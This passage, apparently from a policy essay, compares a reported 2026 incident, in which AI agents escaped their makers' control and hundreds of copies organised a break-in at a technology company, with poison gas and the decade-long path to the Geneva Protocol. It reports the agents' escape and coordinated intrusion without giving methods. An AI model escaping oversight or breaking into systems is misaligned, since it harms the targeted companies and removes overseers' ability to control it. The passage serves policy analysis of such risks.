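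The break-in is a much weaker warning than gas was. Gas injured hundreds of thousands of soldiers, who went home to every country that had to vote on a ban. The agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage. China can also treat the break-in as one American company's mistake, although Amodei insists that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The military lessons of the two also differed. Gas had disappointed the generals, which made it easier to renounce. The agents showed that AI can escape its makers' control, and also that hundreds of copies can organise themselves and break into a well-known technology company. Safety researchers will focus on the loss of control in METR's report, but an officer in an American or Chinese cyber command may be more interested in the agents' ability to organise and carry out the break-in.

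Even after the chlorine attack at Ypres, it took ten years to reach the Geneva Protocol. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, then long before ten years have passed since a warning in July 2026, a few hundred chips will be enough to train a model that takes 10^26 operations today.
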